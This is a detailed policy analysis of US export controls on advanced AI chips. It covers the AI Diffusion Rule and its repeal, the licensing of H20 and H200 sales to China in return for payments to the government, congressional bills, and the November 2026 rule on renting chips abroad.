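BIS would presume approval of license applications until the total it had licensed to a country reached the quota, and deny them after that. Each application would have to include a purchase order, making it harder for a buyer to reserve part of the quota for chips it might never order. Licenses would generally last one year instead of four. Chips that broke or left the country would no longer count toward the quota. If a government assured Washington that it would protect the chips, BIS could double that country's quota.

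India had the same quota as Iceland. *The Parting Blow*, a summary of the rule by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, also highlighted that the rule used a single figure for every country.

Small orders needed no license. Under the Low Processing Performance exception, any buyer without ties to the embargoed group could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s. The White House gave the same conversion, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). The seller had to ship directly to the buyer, without a distributor, and send BIS a certificate that the buyer was still under its limit. Shipments of about 200 H100s or more also required advance notice. The limit applied to the parent company, so a buyer could not increase its allowance by setting up subsidiaries.

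The quota counted only licensed chips, so the exemption did not limit a country's total. Thirty unrelated companies that each bought the exempt maximum would have received more compute in one year than the quota allowed in three. The exemption did keep each unlicensed buyer small. At full theoretical speed, 1,700 H100s would take nearly two years to perform 10²⁶ operations, the level at which BIS placed the next generation of advanced models. A cluster of 50,000 would take about 23 days, or perhaps two or three months at the speeds real training runs reach, so a single buyer with a country's entire quota could have trained such a model. BIS expected leading developers to be using far larger clusters by then.

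| Route | Who shared the limit | Limit in TPP | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small-order exemption | One company and its subsidiaries | 26.9 million a year | 1,700 |
| Ordinary licenses | All license applicants in one country | 790 million for 2025–2027 | 50,000 |
| Ordinary licenses, with government assurances | All license applicants in one country | Up to 1.58 billion for 2025–2027 | 100,000 |
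| National operator authorization | One company in one country | 633 million in early 2025, rising to 5.064 billion in 2027 | 40,000, rising to 320,000 |

### What an approved data center operator had to do

A company that wanted more chips could apply to become a "validated end user", which would let it receive them without a separate license for each sale. BIS had opened this status to data centers in October 2024, and the Diffusion Rule split it into a national and a universal version.

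The national authorization covered one company in one country, and its chips did not count toward the country's quota. BIS set the limits to keep each operator about 12 months behind the cluster size needed for the most advanced models. The limits rose eightfold in three years because BIS wanted to preserve a lead over the rest of the world while compute kept growing, whereas a plan to halt development would need a fixed limit.

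Only companies from the United States and its partners could get the universal authorization, which let them build data centers anywhere outside the embargoed group. It limited how they divided their compute:

- no more than 25 percent outside the partner countries
- no more than 7 percent in any single country outside them
- for American companies, no more than 50 percent outside the United States

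An American company with a million H100-equivalents could have put up to 250,000 of them in middle-group countries, with no more than 70,000 in any one country. In Brazil, 70,000 would have exceeded the standard quota for all ordinary license applicants combined.

These shares depended on a company's worldwide total, so BIS also had to know about chips inside the United States. The rule (reproduced in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, as *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*, 2025) required only operators that wanted the authorization to report twice a year on the chips at each facility and account for any they had lost, broken or resold. These reports would have given BIS a partial register of American compute, which export law does not otherwise provide.

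The security conditions required data centers to meet a strict federal standard for cloud services, and an outside assessor had to certify this every year. The core server areas could not have windows. Operators had to guard the site around the clock or install an alarm system with a 15-minute response time. They also had to screen staff for past work for the Chinese government or military, track chips in transit, report thefts within 30 days and end any dependence on Chinese AI chips. Applicants for the national authorization had to show how they would confirm that chips had stayed in the country, for example by timing signals to nearby servers.

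The rule also limited use. Without permission from BIS, an operator could not train a closed model above the 10²⁶ threshold in a middle-group country, or rent out chips for that purpose to a company based in one. The operator could still rent out chips to run finished models. BIS could inspect records and facilities and revoke the authorization. Together these terms come close to a license for possession and use, since they would have bound the owner for as long as it kept its approved status.

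### The control on model weights

The rule also placed the first US export control on AI models themselves. It covered their weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model and more easily remove its safeguards. BIS created a category, 4E091, for the weights of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, about five times as many as GPT-4 took. The category included only closed models, whose developers have not published the weights. BIS called training compute a reasonable proxy for a model's abilities and said it would consider better measures if they appeared.

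An American developer with such a model could have given the weights to a French company without a license, or stored them in its own data center in Brazil if the site met the security standards. It would have needed a license to give them to a Brazilian bank, and BIS would have presumed denial. BIS reasoned that a single leak could be irreversible because weights are easy to copy. The bank could still have used the model over the internet, since BIS placed no new restriction on that.

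BIS also claimed jurisdiction over weights that foreign developers produced on chips subject to US export law. It warned American cloud companies that helping a customer from outside the partner group train a model above the threshold was a red flag, and it required them to ask whether the customer planned to export the weights.

The rule exempted published weights because BIS judged that, for the time being, the benefits of open models to researchers and small companies outweighed the risks. A developer that could not get a license to send its weights to a Brazilian bank could therefore have published them instead. The rule also exempted any closed model less capable than the best open one, because BIS reasoned that nobody would bother to steal it. If a Chinese company had published a very strong model, American developers could have exported any weaker model without a license.

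As before, an American company needed no license to train a model of any size at home.

### The case for the rule and the case against it

For someone who wants governments to license compute, the rule was attractive because it counted compute by owner and country, limited how much most of them could acquire, and made large allowances conditional on security. It also addressed the problem of companies designing chips to fall just below a threshold, at least for chips in the upper tier of 3A090. Buyers could not get around the quotas by buying more of the weaker chips in that tier, because the quotas applied to the combined TPP of all the chips.

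Critics objected to the burden on friendly countries and on American companies. Morrison Foerster reported at the time that chip and AI executives had told the Biden administration the rule would slow development, and that EU officials feared for their supply of chips. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI* (2025) reports that allies and American companies also argued that the rule could weaken competitiveness. Once a country had used up its quota, BIS would have refused ordinary license applications even from harmless buyers. When the Trump administration dropped the rule, BIS said that it harmed relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status", in a statement quoted by the research company Kharon.

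Another objection was that quotas would push customers toward Chinese suppliers. Gayed asserts that the rule drove allied governments to negotiate with non-American suppliers, but he gives no examples. The objection is most plausible for governments planning very large data centers, since small buyers would have stayed within the exemption. The other US controls weakened the Chinese alternative by making it hard for Chinese chip designers to use the best foundries and memory. An approved operator would also have had to give up Chinese AI chips to get American ones. Because the quotas were never enforced, it is unknown whether they would have driven customers away overall, or whether such a small bureau could have kept track of chips in more than 100 countries.

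### Eighteen months of non-enforcement

On May 13, 2025, the Commerce Department announced in a press release that it had told its officials not to enforce the rule, which it called "ill-conceived and counterproductive". It promised a formal repeal and a replacement, but the rule stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations for the next year and a half. The law firm Pillsbury wrote that companies had to decide for themselves how much risk to take. Senator Elizabeth Warren asked GAO to examine whether the department could suspend enforcement by press release. On May 12, 2026, GAO concluded in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the non-enforcement policy was itself a rule, which the department should have submitted to Congress, and that the Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect.

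The suspension also cast doubt on the headquarters rule, which had required licenses for exports to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries since November 2023. For upper-tier chips, the Diffusion Rule had made this requirement part of the new worldwide license requirement. When BIS stopped enforcing the worldwide requirement, exporters could reasonably ask whether they still needed a license to sell H100s to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Germany. The doubt was limited to upper-tier chips, the most important ones, because the requirement for weaker chips had not changed.

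BIS did not settle the question until May 31, 2026, when its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) stated that the license requirement for such subsidiaries still applied because it predated the Diffusion Rule. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that the non-enforcement policy therefore covered only sales that did not involve companies from embargoed countries or Macau. Until further notice, BIS let genuine data center operators keep using and servicing chips they already had. It did not say how many chips Chinese subsidiaries had bought during the year of uncertainty.

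The promised replacement was slow to appear. Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Sends AI Action Plan Final Rule to OMB* (2026), a blog post, reported in February 2026 that the White House budget office had received a draft for review. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* had suggested possible replacements ranging from a stricter worldwide license to controls aimed at smuggling hotspots such as Southeast Asia. BIS ended up closer to the targeted approach. On November 19, 2026, it repealed most of the Diffusion Rule as part of a new rule on renting chips to Chinese companies. BIS did not mention the repeal in its announcement of the new rule (BIS, 2026).

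The repeal removed the control on model weights, the quotas, the small-order exemption and the worldwide license requirement. According to Gayed, it also removed the authorizations for data center operators. BIS now requires licenses for named countries, buyers and uses.

Two parts of the rule survived, according to Morrison Foerster. One is a license exception for manufacturing, which lets private companies outside the embargoed group receive advanced chips to develop, make or store such products, but not to train models. The other is the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips. BIS therefore still has jurisdiction over foreign-made H100s, even where the buyer no longer needs a license.

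## Licenses for H20 and H200 sales to China

Under the presumption of denial, the license requirement for advanced AI chips had been close to a ban on selling them to China. In 2025 and 2026, the Trump administration used the same requirement to allow some sales, on conditions that included a payment to the government.

### From the H20 to the H200

Nvidia designed the H20 to fall just below the 2023 thresholds, so it could sell the chip in China without a license until April 2025, when the US government began requiring one and shipments stopped. Three months later, the administration assured Nvidia that it could resume shipments. Becher notes in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* that this followed intense lobbying by Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive. AMD also won clearance for its MI308 chip. In August, the government announced that it would take 15 percent of the revenue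 from these sales.

The license requirement stayed in place throughout, and officials published no new rule to stop the trade or to restart it.

Trump also suggested in August that he might allow a version of Blackwell, Nvidia's newest generation of chips at the time, with 30 to 50 percent of its performance removed. In December 2025 he decided instead to allow sales of an older chip, the H200, to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25 percent of the revenue. The H200 belongs to the Hopper generation, like the H100 and H20. It has the same TPP as the H100, about 15,800, but more and faster memory. Its TPP is nearly seven times that of the H20, which the government had blocked eight months earlier.

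### The rule of January 15, 2026

BIS set out the terms in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The rule replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for exports to China and Macau of chips that meet two limits:

- a TPP below 21,000
- total memory bandwidth, the speed at which the chip exchanges data with its memory, below 6,500 gigabytes a second

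The H200 is well below both limits, with a memory bandwidth of 4,800 GB/s. AMD's MI325X, the other chip BIS named, has a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of 6,000 GB/s, so BIS seems to have set the limits to fit products it had already decided to allow. It also limited memory bandwidth, which 3A090 leaves out.

The volume limit depends on American sales of the same chip:

TPP exported to China and Macau ≤ 50% of TPP shipped to US customers for use in the United States

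Exports of a chip to China are limited to half the number shipped to US customers between its first commercial shipment in the United States and the date of the application. If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to American customers, it could send up to 500,000 to China. A chip made only for China could not qualify, because it would have no US shipments. This removes the incentive to design chips specifically for China, which produced the A800, H800 and H20. But the limit applies to each product separately and does not cap China's total, unlike the fixed national quotas of the Diffusion Rule.

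The seller must also certify that the exports will not delay any American order for its advanced chips or use factory capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for American users. It does not have to certify this for buyers in other countries, such as Britain or Japan.

Before each shipment leaves the United States, an independent laboratory must confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the license application states. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, do the testing there, and have no financial stake in the sale. It may test a sample that it chooses itself. The testing guards against a seller shipping a more powerful chip than the one BIS approved, but it doesn't show where the chips go afterward.

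The remaining conditions deal with the buyer. The seller must describe the security of the buyer's site and confirm that the chips are not for military use or for anyone on the Entity List. The buyer must have procedures for screening remote users, and the seller must give BIS a list of intended remote users from China and seven other countries, including Russia and Iran. If the buyer rents out computing power, the seller must verify that nobody will pass the weights of a model trained on the chips to a user not named in the license application, unless BIS agrees.

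On paper, the license covers not just the transfer of a chip but also who may use it and what may happen to the models it trains. Compliance is difficult to check. BIS promised to confirm the certifications routinely, but the American seller bases them largely on what a Chinese customer has told it, and auditors found that BIS had left many of its earlier inspections in China and Hong Kong unfinished.

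The easier review covers only chips exported from the United States to a user in China or Macau. BIS kept the presumption of denial for chips sent from a third country, for resale within China, and for Chinese companies' data centers abroad. A Chinese cloud company therefore had a better chance of getting H200s for a data center in Shanghai than for one in Malaysia, where American officials could inspect them more easily. BIS gave no reason for this, but the requirement to ship from the United States helped the government collect its money.

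### Charging for a license

The 15 percent share of H20 revenue was open to two legal objections. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 forbids charging a fee in connection with submitting, processing or considering a license application. The Constitution forbids any tax or duty on "Articles exported from any State". In 1998 the Supreme Court relied on that clause to strike down a harbor tax on exports because the tax rose with the value of the cargo instead of the cost of the service, and a percentage of sales also rises with value.

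The government could reply that the companies agreed to pay, that a share of revenue is not a processing fee, and that a chip shipped straight from Taiwan to China is not exported from any American state. The companies' agreement is a weak defense if officials would have refused the license without the payment.

The administration collected its share of H200 sales differently, through an import duty. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, Trump signed a proclamation on the same day as the new rule, putting a 25 percent duty on advanced chips that are made abroad and pass through the United States on their way to foreign customers. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so a chip bound for China first travels to the United States, where a laboratory tests it and the government taxes it as an import.

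An import duty avoids the ban on license fees and, at least formally, the ban on export taxes. But the duty exempts chips imported to support the American technology supply chain and domestic manufacturing, so a challenger could argue that it is really a tax on exports. The challenger could also point out that the chips are now routed through the United States and therefore exported from an American state. The sellers are best placed to bring such a case, but they would be challenging the arrangement that allows their sales.

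The charge also affects the agency's incentives. Because licenses are no longer free, an official who refuses one for security reasons gives up revenue for the Treasury.

### What BIS approved

Export license applications are normally confidential, but the 2018 act lets certain members of Congress release them. Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, did so on November 19, 2026. According to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026), companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China. BIS had approved about 26 percent of them, or 879,868 chips according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). The committee's announcement did not separate refused applications from pending ones.

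The approvals ran from December 2025 through May 2026. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) describes the tables, which BIS had dated May 11, and lists these buyers, some of which applied through subsidiaries:

| Buyer | Nvidia chips | AMD chips |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| Tencent | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | – |
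| DiDi | – | 75,000 |
| Kuaishou | – | 75,000 |
| Baidu | 43,000 | – |
| BYD | 4,000 | – |

The repeated figure of 75,000 suggests that officials were applying a ceiling for each buyer and supplier. The January rule contains no such ceiling, so if there was one, BIS set it in individual licensing decisions that outsiders could not see until Mast released them.

If the approved chips were all H200s or MI325Xs, they were equivalent to at least 880,000 H100s. By comparison, the Diffusion Rule would have given India, a friendly country, a standard quota equivalent to 50,000 H100s for three years.

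Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026) notes that Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD are on the Defense Department's list of alleged Chinese military companies. The list does not itself forbid exports, and Inquisitr adds that some buyers were put on it only after BIS had approved their licenses. But the January rule excludes military users, so BIS must have concluded that these companies were not military users under its own rules. Mast's committee also alleged that Nvidia had asked to rely on possible smuggling fronts for some of the sales.

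### What arrived, and how Beijing responded

BIS had marked the entries "Approved, not shipped". Shepardson and Freifeld of Reuters reported that in May 2026 about ten Chinese companies had clearance to buy the H200, but none had received any. Later that year, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told the House committee that shipments had begun but were "very few".

Nvidia's sales of licensed Hopper products to China then rose to $2.4 billion in the quarter ending October 25, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). On November 17, Colette Kress, who had replaced Huang as chief executive on an interim basis, announced that the company had stopped shipping them. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent.

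By then the Chinese government was the main obstacle. It had banned purchases of the H20 and another reduced-performance Nvidia chip in the autumn of 2025, and in 2026 it limited imports of the H200. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters report, cites two people who said about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong. Several large Chinese internet companies had each received about 10,000. Officials had reportedly told companies that they could buy a limited number for training models, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in total, but should prefer Chinese chips for running models.

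The stockpile is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. If the quarter's $2.4 billion had paid for 600,000 chips, each would have cost $4,000, a small fraction of the going price. Unless the sources overstated the number of chips, Nvidia must have sold most of them in other quarters or not yet counted them as sales.

A legal H200 sale therefore needed permission from both BIS, which wanted to limit how much computing power China got, and Beijing, which wanted to limit how much of that power came from American chips. Chinese companies wanted more American chips than either government allowed. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million of a weaker Nvidia graphics card that complied with US export rules, worth more than $35 billion at list prices.

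### The arguments for selling

Kessler defended the policy in a Bureau of Industry and Security press release, arguing that controls should change with technology and that selling the H200 under conditions "will strengthen the American technology ecosystem". By this reasoning, Chinese developers who build on Nvidia's chips and software will keep buying them, and their money will pay for American research instead of Huawei's. Huang made the same case in April 2026, calling it "a disservice to our country" to give up the Chinese market, as quoted in Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). The administration also argued that the chips on offer were generations behind the latest ones, as Axios' *GOP effort to thwart chip sales to China gains steam* (2026) reports.

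Revenue was another argument for allowing the sales. Trump said the policy would support jobs and manufacturing and benefit taxpayers, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. If the duty applied to the full price, the $2.4 billion in sales would have raised about $600 million for the Treasury.

Legal sales might also reduce smuggling, since a company that can buy from Nvidia has less reason to pay a middleman. Legal sales have been too small to show whether this is true. By the end of October 2026, an unofficial seller in China could ask more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. A server with Blackwell chips, which BIS was not licensing for China, cost more than 20 million yuan. Cheap, plentiful legal H200s would probably shrink the unofficial market for H200s more than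 the one for Blackwell chips.

### The arguments against

*Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025), from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, makes the most detailed case against selling chips to China. It was published before the H200 decision and examines a chip stronger than the H200, the B30A, a reduced version of Blackwell that Nvidia was reportedly designing for China. The B30A was to have half the performance of Nvidia's top chip, the B300, at half the price, so a Chinese company could buy twice as many and connect them. The paper estimates that an equally powerful cluster would cost about 20 percent more, a difference that a state subsidy could cover.

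The report estimated how much new computing power each country would acquire in 2026, measured in B300s. It expected American companies to produce the equivalent of 6.89 million and Chinese companies 167,000. If China got none of the American chips and US buyers took 75 percent of them, the comparison would be:

(6.89 million × 0.75) ÷ 167,000 ≈ 31

The United States would gain 31 times as much as China. If smugglers moved 4 percent of American production to China, the ratio would drop to between 11 and 12, because China makes so few chips that even a small inflow multiplies its supply. If China bought B30As in proportion to its share of Nvidia's revenue before the 2022 controls, the ratio would be about 4. In the most aggressive export scenario, China would gain slightly more than the United States.

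The B30A would have a TPP of more than 28,000, too high for the January 2026 rule, so these export scenarios overstate what BIS has allowed. But the same method works for the H200. A B300 has nearly four times the TPP of an H200, so 880,000 H200s would be equivalent to about 230,000 B300s, more than the Chinese production the analysis assumed for the whole year. If all of them had arrived in 2026 without reducing American supply, the ratio of 31 would have fallen to about 13.

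Sales to China may also reduce American supply. A downgraded chip uses the same factory lines, packaging and high-bandwidth memory as a top chip, so when these are scarce, each chip made for China displaces one for another buyer. BIS wrote its supply conditions to prevent this, but a seller can show that no American order is late more easily than it can prove what a foundry would otherwise have made.

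Responding to the argument about dependence, the Institute for Progress said Huawei could not fill the Chinese market anyway. Estimates put Huawei's 2025 output at 1 to 4 percent of American production, because export controls had cut it off from the machines and memory it needed. The think tank also expected the Chinese government to create demand for Chinese chips by restricting American ones, regardless of what the US allowed companies to sell. That prediction has held up well. A related prediction, that restrictions on Nvidia's chips would be short-lived or reduced in scope, has been less accurate. A year later, the Chinese government had let in some H200s but still withheld approval for large imports. While that continues, American licenses give China less computing power than critics feared, and they also make it less dependent on American chips than defenders hoped.

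### Congress asks for a say

Mast introduced the AI Overwatch Act in December 2025, soon after Trump approved H200 sales. Reuters' *House GOP Pushes Bill to Control AI Chip Shipments to China* (2026) says the bill would give two congressional committees 30 days to review chip licenses and potentially block them. David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, opposed it, but the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 2, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026). The committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, advances AI Overwatch Act* (2026) says the bill would also write some of the January rule's security conditions into law.

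A review period may give lawmakers less power than it appears to. Under a 1983 Supreme Court decision, Congress can generally overturn an executive decision only by passing a measure that the President can veto, and this President wanted the sales. With thirty days' notice, lawmakers would still learn facts like those in Mast's tables before the chips shipped, instead of half a year later.

In July 2026, Senator Jim Banks got a version of the bill into the Senate's annual defense bill (WBIW, *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026). Beijing denounced the move as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). Nvidia had lobbied successfully against a similar measure the year before. After Huang resigned in November 2026, House Speaker Mike Johnson spoke of a growing consensus for limits on chip exports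 (Reuters, *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction*, 2026). On December 3, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott signaled his support for the chip measures (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026).

Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Scott's approval was the last the negotiators needed to add three bills to the defense package, which Congress had not yet passed. The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress its 30-day window for licenses on other advanced chips. The Chip Security Act would require tracking of exported chips, and the MATCH Act would tighten controls on chipmaking equipment.

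Unlike a license requirement, the 18-month bar would leave BIS no discretion. Within one year, officials used their licensing power under the same statute to block the H20, allow it for a price, and then allow a chip nearly seven times as powerful. People who want domestic compute licenses to halt the development of superintelligence would face the same problem, since a later administration could keep the licensing office open and start approving applications. To prevent that, they would need a law that bars officials from approving specified training runs or data centers. A later Congress could still change that law, and the proposed Blackwell ban already has an end date.

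## The 2026 rule on renting chips abroad

A Chinese company that cannot buy an advanced AI chip may still be able to rent one over the internet. Until November 2026, renting usually required no US license if the chips were outside China and their owner had no Chinese parent company. Beijing's import limits did not apply either, because the chips never entered China.

### Why renting was not an export

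In January 2009, BIS advised in a written opinion that providing computing capacity over a network is not subject to the EAR, and it reaffirmed this in 2014. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that BIS treated software similarly. An American company could let foreigners use a program on its server without exporting it, as long as they could not download it and received no code, license key or controlled technology.

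This reading fits the ordinary meaning of "export." When a developer in Shanghai trains a model in a Singapore data center, data crosses the border but the chips stay in Singapore. BIS adopted the reading years before anyone built a large language model, when much less depended on it.

The 2023 headquarters rule didn't cover renting, because it applied only to companies that received the chips themselves. BIS narrowed this gap slightly in May 2025 but still let commercial developers rent chips. It warned that cloud companies and their suppliers might need a license if they knew that a Chinese customer would train models for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction.

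By August 2026, the US government was mapping how Chinese AI companies legally rented Nvidia chips overseas, according to *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026). Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, had drawn attention to the practice.

### Two earlier attempts

The Commerce Department had first tried to find out who was renting. In January 2024 it proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers, much as banks do, and make sure their foreign resellers did the same. The companies would have collected names, addresses, payment details and IP addresses, and reported any foreign customer who trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. The department could have barred particular customers, but an ordinary rental would not have needed a license.

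The proposal was based on emergency powers and a 2021 executive order about hackers who rent American servers, not export law. It covered only American cloud companies and their resellers, so it would not have applied to an independent operator in Singapore. The department had not finalized it when President Biden left office.

The Remote Access Security Act would instead amend the export statute, the Export Control Reform Act, which lets BIS control exports, reexports and in-country transfers. The bill would add remote access, roughly a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network from another location. BIS could then require a license for the rental itself, even if no chip was transferred. The House passed the bill in January 2026. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an analysis by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, still listed it on December 4 among legislation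 "on the way".

Chinese companies expected restrictions. Bot Mutiny's *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad, Reuters Reports* (2026) summarizes a November 12 Reuters report that cites three unnamed people. According to the report, one large Chinese cloud provider was discussing whether to lock in capacity overseas, and smaller AI labs were considering similar steps in Southeast Asia. They feared that a scandal at Nvidia would help the bill pass. Jensen Huang had just resigned as chief executive after admitting an affair with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US officials suspect of diverting Nvidia chips. BIS released its own rule four days after the Reuters report, without waiting for Congress.

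### The knowledge test

The rule took effect on November 19, 2026, and added section 744.24 to the EAR. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) uses "SI", for Super Intelligence, throughout because an executive order substituted that term for "artificial intelligence". In the rule, "SI" means ordinary AI, so "SI semiconductors" are AI chips.

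Under the new section, a seller needs a license if it knows that its chips will go into a data center that will supply a large amount of computing power to a Chinese company. A "Chinese" company here is any company covered by the headquarters rule. The section covers the chips in 3A090 and the computers in 4A090, but not high-bandwidth memory sold separately. It also covers indirect access, so a data center operator can't avoid the rule by renting to a reseller that the operator knows will serve a Chinese developer.

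The EAR define knowledge to include awareness that something is highly probable, and officials can infer such awareness from a seller's willful avoidance of the facts. BIS also expects sellers, data centers and foreign chip factories to investigate their customers, including any indirect Chinese ownership or control. But a seller that checks carefully and is still deceived lacks the knowledge that triggers the requirement.

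BIS will review applications case by case. This is more lenient than its policy on data centers that Chinese companies own abroad, for which it has kept a presumption of denial. A Chinese company that wants to use 1,000 H100s in Germany therefore has a better chance, on paper, if it rents them from a German company than if it owns them.

### The threshold in chips and racks

The license requirement applies to access above 12 million TPP. In H100s, that is:

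12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760

Newer chips reach the threshold in much smaller numbers. Nvidia's B300 performs about 15,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of 15,000 × 4 = 60,000. Nvidia sells chips of this kind in a rack of 72, the GB300, and three racks exceed the threshold.

| Hardware | Approximate TPP | Most a Chinese customer could rent without exceeding 12 million |
|---|---|---|
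| One H100 | 15,800 | 759 |
| Server with eight H100s | 126,400 | 94 |
| GB200 rack with 72 Blackwell chips | 2,880,000 | 4 |
| GB300 rack with 72 newer Blackwell chips | 4,320,000 | 2 |

A customer just below the threshold could not train a leading model in a reasonable time. At full theoretical speed, 759 H100s would need about ten months to perform the operations used to train GPT-4, and over four years to reach 10²⁶ operations. Real runs take longer. But the same chips could train smaller models, or run a finished model for many users.

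BIS thus set the limit well below the level that worried it in January 2025. The new limit is less than half of what most foreign companies could have bought each year under the AI Diffusion Rule's small-order exemption, though that exemption excluded Chinese companies.

The rule's reach depends on whose use counts toward the 12 million. Suppose ten Chinese startups each rent 100 H100s in the same data center. Morrison Foerster describes a threshold for such companies' total access at the data center, which these ten would exceed. Wiley describes a threshold for computing power supplied to "an entity", which would leave each startup far below it. BIS uses both the singular and the plural in its introduction to the rule, so a cautious operator will add the customers together.

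### Linked data centers

BIS also adds up computing power across "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. If an operator connects two sites and gives a Chinese developer 400 H100s at each, the total is 800, or 12.64 million TPP, and the seller needs a license.

The data center threshold counts chips together, which 3A090 doesn't do, so an operator can't get under it by using a larger number of the weaker chips in that category. Nor can an operator get under it by splitting the work between connected buildings.

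A customer can still split its business between companies. If a Chinese developer rents 700 H100s from each of five unrelated operators, no site exceeds the threshold and no operator has to know about the others. This suits running a finished model better than training a large one, because copies of a finished model can answer users' questions separately at each site. Chips training one large model exchange results constantly, and linking the sites well enough for that would raise the question of whether they were linked data centers.

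### When the use changes after the sale

Rental customers come and go, so a check made at the time of sale would soon be out of date. BIS therefore applied the control to later changes of use, which the EAR already counted as in-country transfers.

Suppose a German company buys 2,000 H100s and honestly tells the seller that it will rent 700 of them to a Chinese developer. Those 700 chips total about 11 million TPP, so the seller needs no license under section 744.24. A year later the developer asks for another 100, which would bring the total to 12.64 million TPP. The data center's owner or operator must now obtain a US license before providing them. This requirement applies even to an owner or operator that bought the chips secondhand and had no part in the original export.

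The German company can't avoid the rule by building the chips into a European server. Morrison Foerster explains that the usual allowance for products with a small share of American parts does not apply when someone in the supply chain knows of a prohibited use.

Data centers that were already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days from the effective date, until February 17, 2027, to get a license to continue. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". BIS is threatening their supply of new chips, which is serious for a company whose customers expect the latest hardware. The deadline also limits what Chinese companies gained by reserving capacity in early November, because long contracts signed before the rule get no more time than short ones. A separate 30-day allowance covers certain shipments already on their way.

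### The exemption for recommender systems

The license requirement does not apply to "commercial recommender systems", such as the software that chooses products for an online shopper or videos for a social media user. BIS judged that these do not pose the same threat to national security. The exemption helps Chinese internet companies with many foreign users, which need computers near those users for reasons largely unrelated to advanced AI.

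The exemption also depends more directly than any other part of the rule on what the chips are doing. Recommender systems and language models can run on the same hardware, so an operator can't tell from a purchase order which its customer intends to run, or whether the customer will switch. To rely on the exemption with confidence, the operator would need a way to see or verify the workload, or at least a contract that forbids other work.

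### Five more countries

The second main part of the rule requires sellers to get a license before sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, five countries that BIS describes as having "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". This requirement applies regardless of who will rent the chips, and it has no 12 million TPP threshold. The Secretary of Commerce can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

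Companies with a US headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt if the seller files reports, which are monthly according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). An American cloud company can therefore equip a data center in Malaysia without a license for each shipment, while a Malaysian or Japanese company building one there needs a license each time. The exemption gives American companies a commercial advantage. It also gives BIS a record of the chips they receive and leaves those chips with owners that US authorities can more easily investigate.

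The exemption covers only the requirement tied to the five countries. If the American company plans to rent more than 12 million TPP in Malaysia to a Chinese developer, section 744.24 still applies.

The same rule repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule, so a seller needs no license to supply H100s to a French-owned data center in France that has no large Chinese customers. BIS may still impose new license requirements on countries that tolerate evasion, lower their status under US export law or place companies there on the Entity List. It also mentions import restrictions. Governments that want American chips thus have a reason to police their own data centers, although BIS has not defined how much evasion amounts to toleration.

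### What the rule licenses

Wiley notes that the rule cuts back the exemption in BIS's old opinions without entirely overturning them. A Chinese developer who logs in to a rented chip is still not exporting anything. The license applicant is the company that ships the chip or, after a change of use, the company that controls it. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a news summary, describes the rule too broadly, as treating remote access as an export.

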